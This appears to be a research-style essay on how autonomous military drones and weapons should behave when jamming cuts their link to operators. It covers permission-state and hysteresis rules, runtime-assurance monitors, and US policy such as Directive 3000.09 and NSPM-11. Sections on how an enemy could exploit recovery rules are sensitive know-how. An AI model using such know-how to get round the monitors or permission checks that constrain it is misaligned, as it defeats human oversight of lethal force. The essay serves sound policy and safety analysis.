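Later trials have mostly left the decision to fire to a person. In 2024 the American company Shield AI flew its V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft in Ukraine against seven jammers at once. On a later flight the aircraft went 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian Buk air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. According to this account, which comes partly from the company, the aircraft navigated reliably and kept its link, but did not attack on its own.

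In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed aircraft, shot down a target drone with a missile after an operator aboard another aircraft authorised the shot. That operator needed a working link, so the test provides little evidence of what the jet should do without one. A year later, a Ukrainian brigade and the manufacturer TENCORE tested AI navigation on a ground robot during a combat mission, which Militarnyi's *Achilles Fighters Test AI KIT in Combat* (2026) calls a world first. Ground robots must cross mud, craters and rubble, so their navigation has lagged behind that of aircraft.

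### The case for a machine that carries on

Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive, makes the military argument in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that a weapon which needs a link fails when its users need it most. American forces might have to fight in the Pacific without reliable communications, and an aircraft that had to turn back whenever a jammer came on would be of little use there.

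Horowitz also argues that using a machine without a link can still involve human judgment. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses AI to find its target where no signal can reach it. A commander has authorised the use of force and an operator has launched the missile, but nobody can override it afterwards. The same is true of many missiles already in service. He extends the argument to a future uncrewed jet ordered to attack enemy bombers, and holds the commander who sent it responsible for what it does.

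The argument is convincing for short flights against distinctive targets. Horowitz thinks autonomy is easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and regards an autonomous tank as one of the hardest cases. But time matters as much as clutter, and the comparison with a missile makes this easy to miss. If *m* is 0.02 per minute, a missile that flies for one minute has a 98 percent chance of arriving while the facts behind its launch still hold. For a drone that searches for two hours, the chance is 9 percent. A commander can reasonably take responsibility for both only if the drone has much tighter limits on where it may look and what it may attack.

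Another argument for carrying on is that a remotely piloted drone jammed over a town may crash with its warhead intact and hurt people. Terminal guidance that steers it the last 300 metres to a tank could be safer for people nearby than an uncontrolled fall. This supports finishing an attack that a person has just approved, but not starting a new search.

### The order that does not arrive

A machine that an enemy cannot jam may also be impossible for its own side to recall. A V2U without a modem cannot receive news that governments have agreed to a ceasefire, that troops have surrendered, or that its target is a hospital. A strike after a ceasefire could restart the fighting, because the other side cannot know it was an accident.

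Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese officer, went on fighting in the Philippines until 1974 because he thought the leaflets announcing the end of the Second World War were an enemy trick. He gave up only when his former commander came in person to relieve him of his orders. His caution made some sense, since an enemy would have had reason to fake such a message. A drone needs a similar safeguard, because if it obeyed any stop signal, the enemy would send one. It therefore has to check each signal for a code that only its own side holds, but even a genuine order fails that check if jamming garbles it.

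For short-range drones, planning can solve most of the problem. Suppose an army launches 12 drones an hour, each with enough fuel for two hours, and a third of them cannot receive messages. When a ceasefire begins, 24 drones are in the air. The army cannot recall eight of them, and the last of those could still attack almost two hours later. If the army stops launching drones two hours before the ceasefire, none will still be flying when it begins. Negotiators can allow for this by setting the start of a ceasefire a few hours ahead, as they often do already so that orders can reach the troops.

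This works only if the machine's endurance is short and its permission to attack runs out with it. The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines applied the same idea to a simpler weapon, requiring floating contact mines to become harmless within an hour after those who laid them lost control of them. A drone crossing an ocean would need far longer than an hour, while one over a town would need less.

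The difficulty is greatest for machines that stay out for weeks, such as an undersea drone waiting near an enemy port. Radio barely penetrates seawater, so the drone would have to come up regularly to listen for a recall, risking discovery each time. Its programmers must decide in advance whether it should keep following its orders or abandon them if it hears nothing. If it keeps following them, it could attack after the war has ended, but if it abandons them, the enemy could prevent an attack by jamming its radio signal.

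## Withdrawing and restoring a machine's permission to act

An attack order that expires after a fixed time deals only with gradual change. A drone can lose its grounds for attacking within a second if smoke hides the target or false satellite signals shift the drone's apparent position. It can seem to regain those grounds just as quickly, so its software needs one rule for withdrawing permission to attack and another for restoring it.

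Burak Oktenli, who compared Midnight Hammer with Epic Fury, proposed such rules in an August 2026 essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. He uses the term "permission state" for the actions a weapon's software may take without new human input. The permission state is an engineering setting, and legal authority stays with commanders and operators. But an enemy who can change what the weapon senses may be able to change the setting.

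### Separate permissions for separate actions

The crudest permission state is a single switch that allows everything or nothing. A better one gives each action its own conditions. Suppose the lieutenant's drone may navigate if it has a reliable position, track an object if its camera works, and nominate a target if its camera and heat sensor both identify the object as a rocket launcher and it can report the object's position. To engage, it must meet all of those conditions, be inside the valley and more than 300 metres from the hospital, and have an operator's confirmation less than three minutes old. Its permission to engage ends at 06:00.

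| What goes wrong | Navigate | Sense | Track | Nominate | Engage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No link for over three minutes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, stored for later | No |
| Satellite position is unreliable | Only home, by stored maps | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The two sensors disagree | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The clock passes 06:00 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

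Every fault in the table stops the drone from firing but leaves it able to do something useful. With its link down, for example, it can still follow the launcher and store the coordinates. The conditions are invented, and a different weapon would need different ones. A missile that hunts ships in open sea, for example, might not need a recent confirmation.

### Oktenli's four-part rule

Oktenli recommends withdrawing permission at once but taking more care before restoring it: "Contract immediately, but recover deliberately." Software often restores permission as soon as a reading crosses back over the threshold, but he argues that a brief return of good data does not show that the problem has gone away.

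His proposal starts with an evidence envelope for each action, a written list of what must currently be true before the software may take it. The conditions for the lieutenant's drone are a simple example. Lawyers and commanders would review the list before the weapon enters service, because nobody can review each decision as fast as the software makes it.

The rules for withdrawing a machine's permission to act need to differ from those for restoring it. If a mandatory condition fails, the permission ends at once. It returns only after the evidence has stayed good for some time, an independent source has confirmed that evidence, or an operator has given new input. One clean image after 30 seconds of corrupted ones should not be enough to restore it.

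Oktenli also wants each permission tied to the evidence that justified it. Suppose the drone confirms a launcher, which then drives behind a barn, and four seconds later the tracker picks up a bus on the far side. Software that has stored only "may engage" could attack the bus. Under his rule, the permission would lapse if the target track, sensor frame, position estimate, AI model or policy changed before the shot. Applied literally, this rule would cancel every permission almost immediately, because a camera produces many frames a second. A workable version would recheck the conditions against each new frame and cancel the permission only if one failed.

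Finally, testers should attack the recovery rule. Most tests of a weapon under jamming check whether its classifier can be fooled. Oktenli proposes that testers also plot the weapon's permissions throughout the attack, to see whether they end when they should, return too early or remain in force after a software update that should have cancelled them.

In a June 2026 essay, also for the Modern War Institute, he argued that this check belongs outside the AI model, ideally in hardware that the model cannot alter. An adversary who can mislead a model about its surroundings may also mislead it about what it is allowed to do. The check would have four possible results: act, hand the decision to a human, hold or abort. A drone without a link cannot hand the decision to a human, so its designers must choose between holding and aborting.

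### A worked example of hysteresis

Engineers use hysteresis to stop a system from switching back and forth around a threshold. A thermostat might turn the heating on at 19°C and off at 21°C so that it does not keep switching on and off around 20°C.

Suppose the drone's software combines its evidence into a score from 0 to 1 every second. One version allows an attack whenever the score is at least 0.70. The other withdraws permission when the score falls below 0.70 and restores it only after three scores in a row above 0.90.

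| Second | Score | Single threshold | With hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | Allowed | Allowed |
| 2 | 0.68 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 3 | 0.71 | Allowed | Withdrawn |
| 4 | 0.69 | Withdrawn | Withdrawn |
| 5 | 0.73 | Allowed | Withdrawn |

The evidence hardly changes, but the single threshold switches the permission four times, which Oktenli calls permission flapping. The version with hysteresis switches it once. If the next scores are 0.91, 0.94, 0.88, 0.93, 0.95 and 0.96, permission returns at 0.96, because the 0.88 restarts the count.

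The waiting time costs little when the evidence is good. If each reading passes the test with probability *p*, independently of the others, the average number of readings before *n* passes in a row is

(1/*p*ⁿ − 1)/(1 − *p*).

If a drone takes one reading a second and needs ten passes in a row to regain permission to act, it waits an average of about 10.6 seconds when 99 percent of its readings pass and 34 minutes when only half pass. If it needed just one pass, the average waits would be about one second and two seconds.

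Control engineers have proposed several conditions for switching from a cautious backup controller back to a more capable one. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) requires the backup to run for a minimum time, while *An Extended Convergence Result for Behaviour Tree Controllers* (2023) replaces the condition "risk OK" with "risk OK for *T* seconds". *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) requires the system to be well inside its safe region before the switch.

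All of these rules have drawbacks. *SOTER* (2018), a framework for programming robots, notes that a narrow margin gives the capable controller more time in charge but makes repeated switching more likely. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) notes that a very strict condition, by contrast, may leave the backup in control longer than desired.

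### How an enemy could use the gaps

Suppose an enemy repeatedly jams the drone for eight seconds and then pauses for two. Under the single threshold, the drone regains permission to attack in every pause, six times a minute, so the enemy controls when it may attack. The enemy could uncover a heated decoy during each pause to draw the drone's fire. If an attack takes four seconds to complete, the pauses could also make the drone start and abandon one attack after another. A rule that requires ten seconds of uninterrupted good signal before restoring permission prevents both, because no pause lasts that long.

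A related attack targets software that lowers its own standards to recover. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), a paper on AI agents, notes that an adversary who can repeatedly trigger such a recovery will wear the safeguard away. It allows only a human decision or slow learning from evidence to loosen a limit. The drone's software must therefore never respond to failures to reach the 0.90 requirement by lowering it.

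Slow recovery also gives the enemy an opening. If the drone needs 30 clean seconds to regain permission to attack, a one-second burst of jamming every 30 seconds can keep it from attacking. The jammer then transmits only about 3 percent of the time, which saves power and makes it harder to find. Oktenli mentions that intermittent jamming can be cheap and hard to locate, and treats this as a reason for slow recovery. That makes sense if the enemy wants to trick the drone into firing, but an enemy who only wants to stop the drone would prefer the slow rule. Fresh input from an operator could restore permission sooner, if the message gets through between bursts.

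### Would jamming create a safe zone?

One objection is that if a weapon loses permission to act under jamming, the enemy can use jammers to create areas safe from it. An army could put a portable jammer beside each of its launchers and leave it on. Goncharuk (2025) shares Horowitz's worry about weapons that depend on a link, and warns in *Chasing True AI Autonomy* of systems that "collapse the moment the battlefield cuts the cord".

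Oktenli replies that the enemy is already jamming, and that letting the weapon keep full permission would not restore the evidence it has lost. Before the mission, he would plan a reduced mode in which the weapon could still do useful work. The lieutenant's drone could move out of the jammer's range, keep its camera on the launcher and send the coordinates to an artillery unit when the link returns. The weapon could also still attack some kinds of target based on several independent sensors aboard it, but would need fresh confirmation from outside to attack others.

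This makes the safe zone smaller but does not remove it. A radio jammer does not blind a camera, so it would not protect a large fixed radar in empty country if planners had allowed the drone to attack it using onboard sensors alone. The jammer would protect a vehicle in a town, where the drone needs a person to have checked the street recently. A launcher that fires and drives away within ten minutes may also escape before the artillery receives its coordinates. A force that adopts the rule has to accept losing some of these targets to avoid attacking the wrong vehicle.

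A delay in restoring permission to fire is much more dangerous in missile defence. The fast missile in the earlier example covers 50 kilometres in 67 seconds. If a short burst of jamming disarmed the battery as the missile came into range, and the battery had to wait 60 seconds to be rearmed, only seven seconds would remain, but the interceptor needs 25. Oktenli accepts that a defensive system facing a mass attack needs a different recovery rule from a drone near civilians, so he prescribes a process instead of a single waiting time.

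Such caution blocks some legitimate actions, and *GATE-DT* (2026) measures how many in online retail. It describes software that limits what an automated shop may do by itself when there are signs of fraud, cyberattack or faulty data. After detecting a problem, the software cut the shop's authority within 24 to 61 milliseconds, and it restored that authority 56 to 118 seconds after the problem ended. In the hardest scenario, it held back 4.1 percent of legitimate actions and prevented about 2.2 unsafe actions for each extra legitimate one it held. The experiment did not vary the waiting time separately, so its results do not show how much of the benefit came from slow recovery. Holding back a legitimate action also does less harm in a shop, which can send a delayed parcel an hour later, than in an air-defence battery, which cannot make up for a missed interception.

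### Fallback controllers in flight

Engineers have built and flown systems that override an untrusted controller, a technique known as runtime assurance. In its most common form, the Simplex architecture, a monitor checks a capable but unproven controller and switches control to a simple, verified one when the vehicle nears a safety limit. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls it a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software.

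The untrusted controller can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly 9g over Arizona in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

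That system hands back control as soon as the aircraft is sure to clear the terrain. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish "unlatched" designs, which return control once the vehicle is back within its safe limits, from "latched" ones, which wait for a separate release condition. Oktenli's rule is latched. A quick release works for the F-16 because its computer can calculate whether the aircraft will clear a mountain, and that calculation does not have to account for deception by an adversary.

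NASA has flown a design closer to Oktenli's. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) reports on 115 flights of small drones between 2021 and 2023. The software recommended landing immediately if navigation or the battery failed, flying to an assigned landing place if the pilot's radio link failed, and hovering if an obstacle was too close. A drone could land immediately from any state, but it could return to autonomous flight only with healthy navigation, a valid route and the pilot's permission.

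On one flight, a brief weakening of the link to the ground station triggered the autopilot's own failsafe, and the drone headed for a landing site. The pilot made it hover, waited about a minute for the signal to recover and only then resumed the route. This matches the quick withdrawal and slow restoration that Oktenli wants, though here the pilot imposed the delay. The software acted on its own recommendations in only 54 of the flights, and the buildings and crowds were virtual. The component that checked each change of flight mode never had to refuse one in the air, so Ancel and colleagues tested its refusals only in the laboratory.

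The US Air Force has gone furthest with AI in the X-62A, a modified F-16. According to The Air Current, the aircraft's "safety trips" date from the late 1990s, monitor more than 200 limits, and were left unchanged when engineers prepared it for machine learning in 2022. AI agents then flew it in dogfights against a crewed F-16, coming as close as 2,000 feet, during a programme of 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in 2026 AI used live infrared data to make 27 intercepts over eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* adds that a parallel test in April tried out rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users.

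These flights are good evidence that a simple monitor can keep an unpredictable controller within physical limits. They are much weaker evidence about permission to attack, because instruments can measure height and speed but not whether a truck is a rocket launcher. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that even for cars, most such work guards against collisions and leaving the road, and does not check whether a command still makes sense for the journey.

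A fallback controller also needs a safe action to switch to. A drone over a town can hold its fire, which is usually safe for the people below, but an air-defence battery under missile attack has no equivalent option, because the people it protects may die if it doesn't fire.

### Testing degraded states

The Pentagon already calls for many of the tests that Oktenli has in mind. Its *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Testers must connect the real system to simulations so that they can safely explore how it fails and how it performs in degraded states. Live-fire testing must include attempts to poison the system's data and evade its recognition. Tests may also cover, for example, cognitive electronic attack, in which a jammer uses AI to adapt. Test organisations must also support the monitoring of weapons in service,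 including ways to disengage them or return them to safer modes.

The 2025 guidebook suggests failure path testing, in which engineers deliberately cut the network, feed in invalid data or exhaust the computer's memory, then check whether the system falls back in a controlled way. The guidebook acknowledges that complex systems can fail in too many ways for testers to map them easily.

Oktenli criticizes standard tests for not explicitly recording the permission state over time. A weapon could pass by hitting the right targets under jamming even if its permission had repeatedly switched on and off. Recording the permission state in simulation would be easy. But even if permission was never wrongly restored in 300 simulated attacks, testers could be 95 percent confident only that the true rate was below about 1 percent for attacks like those simulated.

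The manual also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. It therefore covers a vision model trained on labelled pictures, but not a language model that plans the drone's route or interprets its orders.

### Problems that slow recovery does not solve

Hysteresis filters out brief fluctuations in the evidence, but not evidence that is consistently wrong. Devitt's cardboard decoy, which scored 0.95, would keep that score for as long as it stood there, and so would pass any waiting time. The formula for the average wait does not apply here because it assumes independent readings, and thirty images of the decoy from the same camera are closer to one piece of evidence than to thirty.

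A second sensor, like a second officer who must agree to a launch, helps much only if its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose a camera and a heat sensor each mistake decoys for launchers 5 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong 0.25 percent of the time. But if decoys with heaters inside fool both sensors in 3 percent of cases, both are wrong at least twelve times as often. Nuclear power plants use different designs to guard against shared software faults, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating critical engineering work, but this costs more and makes testing harder.

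People can also weaken the rule. A pilot told researchers that a single false activation of the F-16's collision system would probably make pilots switch it off. A commander whose drones keep returning with unused warheads has a similar reason to lower the recovery threshold from 0.90 to 0.75. Lowering it may be justified, since the right threshold depends on the mission. Abuse would be harder if any commander could raise the threshold but only the officials who approved the original rule could lower it. If those officials take a day to answer, though, commanders will want permission to lower it themselves.

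## What doctrine and policy require

Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, sets rules for how the Pentagon designs, tests and approves them. It leaves most choices about a broken communications link to the officials who apply it, and contains no waiting times or recovery thresholds like those Oktenli proposes. The latest public version took effect in January 2023, and the White House ordered an update in June 2026.

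### Human judgment without a human in the loop

The directive requires the Pentagon to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person has to approve each attack, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2023 text either. Michael Horowitz, who then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

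The directive never defines an appropriate level, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that it does not make clear who decides. The vagueness is useful because a ship's gun facing ten missiles needs different human oversight from a drone over a town, but it also means the phrase rules out very little until somebody interprets it.

Human Rights Watch also criticises the 2023 revision for deleting several references to "control". A Pentagon official replied that the word had raised questions about how control differs from judgment. A commander can exercise judgment before launch by choosing the target, the area and the hours. Control, as Human Rights Watch uses the word, also includes a physical act that prevents harm, which nobody can perform on a drone that no longer receives signals. A policy based on judgment can therefore allow a weapon to keep fighting without a link more easily than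 one based on control.

### Limits on time and area

The directive's most concrete rule is that a weapon must finish its engagements within a period and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". The 2012 version limited only time. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted that version, concludes in *Noteworthy* (2023) that the Pentagon can no longer field an autonomous weapon without limits on both time and area.

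Suppose the lieutenant's drone may attack launchers in the valley until 06:00, and a launcher drives out of the valley while the drone is chasing it. The drone could ask for permission to continue if it had a working link, but without one it has to break off. This is the closest the 2023 text comes to a rule for lost links, though losing the link does not by itself require the drone to stop. If the link fails at 03:00 and the launcher stays in the valley, the drone may go on attacking until 06:00, provided the commander intended that.

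The directive also sets no maximum time or area. A commander could choose a period of 24 hours and a square 50 kilometres across, or 2,500 square kilometres, and the weapon would comply with the time and area rule as long as it stayed within those limits. Other rules, including the law of war, might still forbid the mission.

In 2012 the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way. The 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The new wording is more realistic, since no series of tests can rule out every failure. It also lets officials decide how much confidence is enough.

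Both versions list degraded communications, jamming and false signals among the possible causes of failure, so designers must account for jamming. But the 2023 glossary adds that minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and states that this does not mean never engaging targets. The directive does not require a weapon to stop whenever it loses its link, although that would be the safest design for bystanders.

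### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, that testers have tried the weapon against realistic enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. None of the listed checks specifically covers what the weapon does when its communications link fails.

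Four kinds of weapon can skip this review, although they still go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval procedures.

| Exempt weapon | Operator's role | What a broken link changes |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode | Selects the targets | The weapon may still finish an attack on a selected target |
| Supervised weapon defending a crewed base, ship or vehicle against an urgent or massed attack | Can stop the weapon | A distant operator can no longer stop it |
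| Supervised weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Can stop the weapon | A distant operator can no longer stop it, and there may be nobody aboard to switch it off |
| Non-lethal electronic attack on equipment | None required | Little |

The supervised weapons in the table may select equipment such as missiles or aircraft as targets, but not people. In 2012 their exemption from senior review covered only weapons located with the people they defended. Scharre explains that those people could shut down a malfunctioning weapon by hand. The 2023 revision dropped that condition and added the exemption for uncrewed vehicles, so the Navy could put a supervised air-defence system on an uncrewed ship without senior review. More weapons are now exempt from review even though their supervision depends entirely on a communications link.

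A strict reading of the directive's glossary would limit the danger. An operator-supervised weapon must let operators end an engagement even during a "weapon system failure", and the definition of failure includes degraded communications. If jamming alone can prevent operators from ending an engagement, the weapon arguably does not qualify as supervised and needs senior review after all. A designer could solve this with a backup link or a timer that makes the weapon cease fire when it loses contact with its operator. But the directive does not spell out this reading, and a programme office under time pressure has little reason to adopt it.

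An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, missions or operating environment change substantially. A software update that let an approved drone search for targets after losing its link would probably require one.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review "in cases of urgent military need". In 2012 all the reviewing officials had to request the waiver together, and it could not remove the requirement for a legal review. Now any one of them can request it, and the waiver provision no longer makes an exception for legal review. The second change has little practical effect, because another paragraph of the directive still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The waiver also leaves the rules on human judgment, time and area in force, but it removes the senior officials' check on whether the weapon complies with them.

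CSIS describes the senior review as "incredibly rigorous", but outsiders cannot judge how it works in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required it, according to Human Rights Watch. After the revision, officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

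### The deleted clause on lost communications

Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could skip senior review only if it was designed so that, in the event of "degraded or lost communications", it would select and attack only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. An administrative revision in 2017 kept this clause, but the 2023 text omits it.

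Under the old clause, a service could ask the senior officials to approve a drone that would hunt for targets after losing its link. The 2023 text covers most of the same cases, because it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from their approval only if none of its modes is meant to be autonomous. A drone that normally waits for an operator to choose a target, but starts searching by itself when an enemy jams it, has an autonomous mode and so is not exempt.

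| What the drone does after losing its link | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Returns home | No senior review | No senior review |
| Attacks the launcher its operator selected | No senior review | No senior review |
| Searches for launchers, as its designers intended | Senior review | Senior review |
| Switches to an unselected target because of a poor design | Arguably senior review | No senior review, but a general duty to minimise failures |

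As the last row shows, the revision dropped the 2012 clause about what a weapon's design allowed. The new exemption depends instead on how people intend the weapon to function, so a drone whose tracker can jump from a truck to a bus stays exempt. Its designers still have to reduce such errors, but only to an acceptable level.

The deletion also makes the policy harder to use. An engineer could learn from one sentence in the 2012 version that lost-link behaviour was a design requirement, but now has to work this out from a phrase about modes and a glossary entry about failure. Neither Scharre's line-by-line commentary nor Human Rights Watch's critique mentions the missing clause. Lauren Kahn's *Decoding the Defense Department’s Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023) describes the update as a clarification rather than a substantial change, which is fair for drones intended to search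 by themselves.

### "Any lawful use" and the dispute with Anthropic

On 9 January 2026, before the Pentagon changed its rules for weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy requiring suppliers to let the military put their models to "any lawful use". Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* notes that the strategy implied a reassessment of earlier restraints.

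Anthropic would not accept those terms for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons might prove important for national defence but that current models were not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. The Pentagon excluded the company in February and March, and the company went to court.

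The Pentagon had a reasonable point about authority. Voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander cannot plan around software whose maker might object in the middle of a war. But restricting AI to "lawful" uses is a weak limit. According to CNN, the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the kill chain they may use AI. Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive or waive its review. The department's own test manual supports Amodei's point about reliability, since it leaves out generative AI until test methods mature.

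The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* divides the dispute into who controls a system after delivery and what the system may lawfully do. It finds that nobody has settled whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress should set the legal limits. Contracts are a poor way to set them, because the public rarely sees the terms and another supplier may accept weaker ones.

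### The unpublished targeting doctrine

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, which opens the way to greater use of AI in choosing targets. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) attributes this to internal documents that Bloomberg had seen. Bloomberg reported on 25 June that the doctrine envisages AI initiating actions while humans monitor them. That would be a move from a human in the loop towards a human on the loop.

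The doctrine's text is not public, so it is unclear which AI-initiated actions it covers. An AI system initiates an action whether it orders a satellite to take another photograph or launches a missile. SoftwareSeni's *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a technology company's blog post, describes commanders who have perhaps only seconds to veto strikes. The known wording does not go that far, though the description may be right. Doctrine does not replace Directive 3000.09, so a weapon that selected and engaged targets under such monitoring would still need senior review or an exemption.

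A human cannot monitor an AI without a communications link, so the doctrine's treatment of jamming matters more than its general description of the human role. If the AI must stop when its monitor loses contact, an enemy can halt it by jamming the link, but if it may continue, it operates without human oversight when conditions are worst. Only the full text would show whether the Pentagon chose one of these options, and which one.

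### NSPM-11 and the overdue directive

On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The update must ensure "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command. The memorandum does not mention a human in the loop, and it leaves the rules on lost communications links to the updated directive.

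The memorandum's general standards conflict when a link breaks. It requires AI systems to be controllable, meaning that people can watch what a system does and correct it, which is impossible when a drone is out of contact. It also requires them to be robust, meaning that they keep performing in varied conditions, including ones outside their intended use. A jammed drone that stops is easier to keep within its orders but less robust than one that carries on. The new directive would have to specify which quality takes priority for each weapon.

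The memorandum also adopts the government's position in the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable or secretly alter an AI system that troops depend on. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Breaking Defense notes that such an exception could cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency uses.

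A week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of a rapid revision. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new text sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes how a fairly obscure document became central to an argument in Washington over military AI.

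The 90 days ended on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have announced a new directive by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text, and there is no new public wording on lost links. An unannounced version could exist, but a law passed in December 2023 would require the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of the change.

NSPM-11 also rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI and national security and the guidance issued with it. That guidance barred agencies from using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions critical to presidential decisions on nuclear weapons (quoted in DiNapoli, 2026, *The End of the Loop*). The public text of NSPM-11 contains no equivalent rule, though it provides for a classified annex. The Pentagon had separately made a similar commitment in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review,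 so the rescission alone does not show that nuclear policy has changed.

### Congress, auditors and the Autonomous Warfare Command

A directive is easy to change, which is one reason to put limits into law. Arms Control Today reports that in the summer of 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons for the annual defence bill. Committee approval is an early step, since both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it.

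The directive's focus on weapons understates the case for legislation on planning software. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, an analyst explains that conventional planning involves many people with different expertise, who check each other's work as they go. AI may consider the same factors, but it is very hard to see how it reached its answer. Bill Bender, a retired lieutenant general and former Air Force chief information officer, says that using AI in these systems "begs for legislative oversight, at a minimum".

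Legislation can also be too rigid. A review period fixed by law might suit a planned strike but prevent a ship from defending itself. Instead of fixing a review period, Congress could require records and reports, including on how often the Pentagon has waived senior review. Congress already requires reports through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. Eisner (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that the projects surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for detecting camouflaged objects. Directive 3000.09 incorporates the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, so such lapses could also affect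 compliance with the directive.

The Pentagon is reorganising to buy and use many more uncrewed weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Hegseth announced the new headquarters on 30 September. Each armed service will also set up its own component, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

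A memo of 30 November requires the Pentagon to nominate a commander for the Autonomous Warfare Command by 7 January 2027 and says the command should be ready for initial operations by 1 October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) explains that a new command of this type needs authorisation from Congress. But according to the memo, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act.

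The command's approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly. As a single headquarters, it could require every supplier to use the same recall codes and the same default behaviour under jamming. This could help when links are lost, because a unit with several types of drone may now have to remember what each one does when cut off. It would also have a strong reason to seek exemptions and waivers, since it must show results within a year. Its mission statement, as Vincent quotes it, mentions adaptation, combat power and cost, but not human judgment.

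### Should the definition cover targeting software?

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, so it normally excludes software that recommends targets. The school in Minab shows why critics want to change that. The directive requires a weapon's data sources to be transparent to, and auditable by, the people responsible for the weapon. That requirement does not apply to a database that only supplies a target list, even though an outdated entry there can send a reliable missile to the wrong building.

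A broader definition would bring targeting software under the directive's rules on realistic testing, trained operators and monitoring after fielding. It would also stop a force from avoiding those rules by dividing a kill chain into parts. If one program chooses a launcher, another picks a missile, and an operator approves the result in 20 seconds, the directive treats the operator as having selected the target, even though the operator did little more than approve the software's choices. DiNapoli argues for meaningful human control of the Pentagon's AI, a standard that could apply to such software as well as to weapons.

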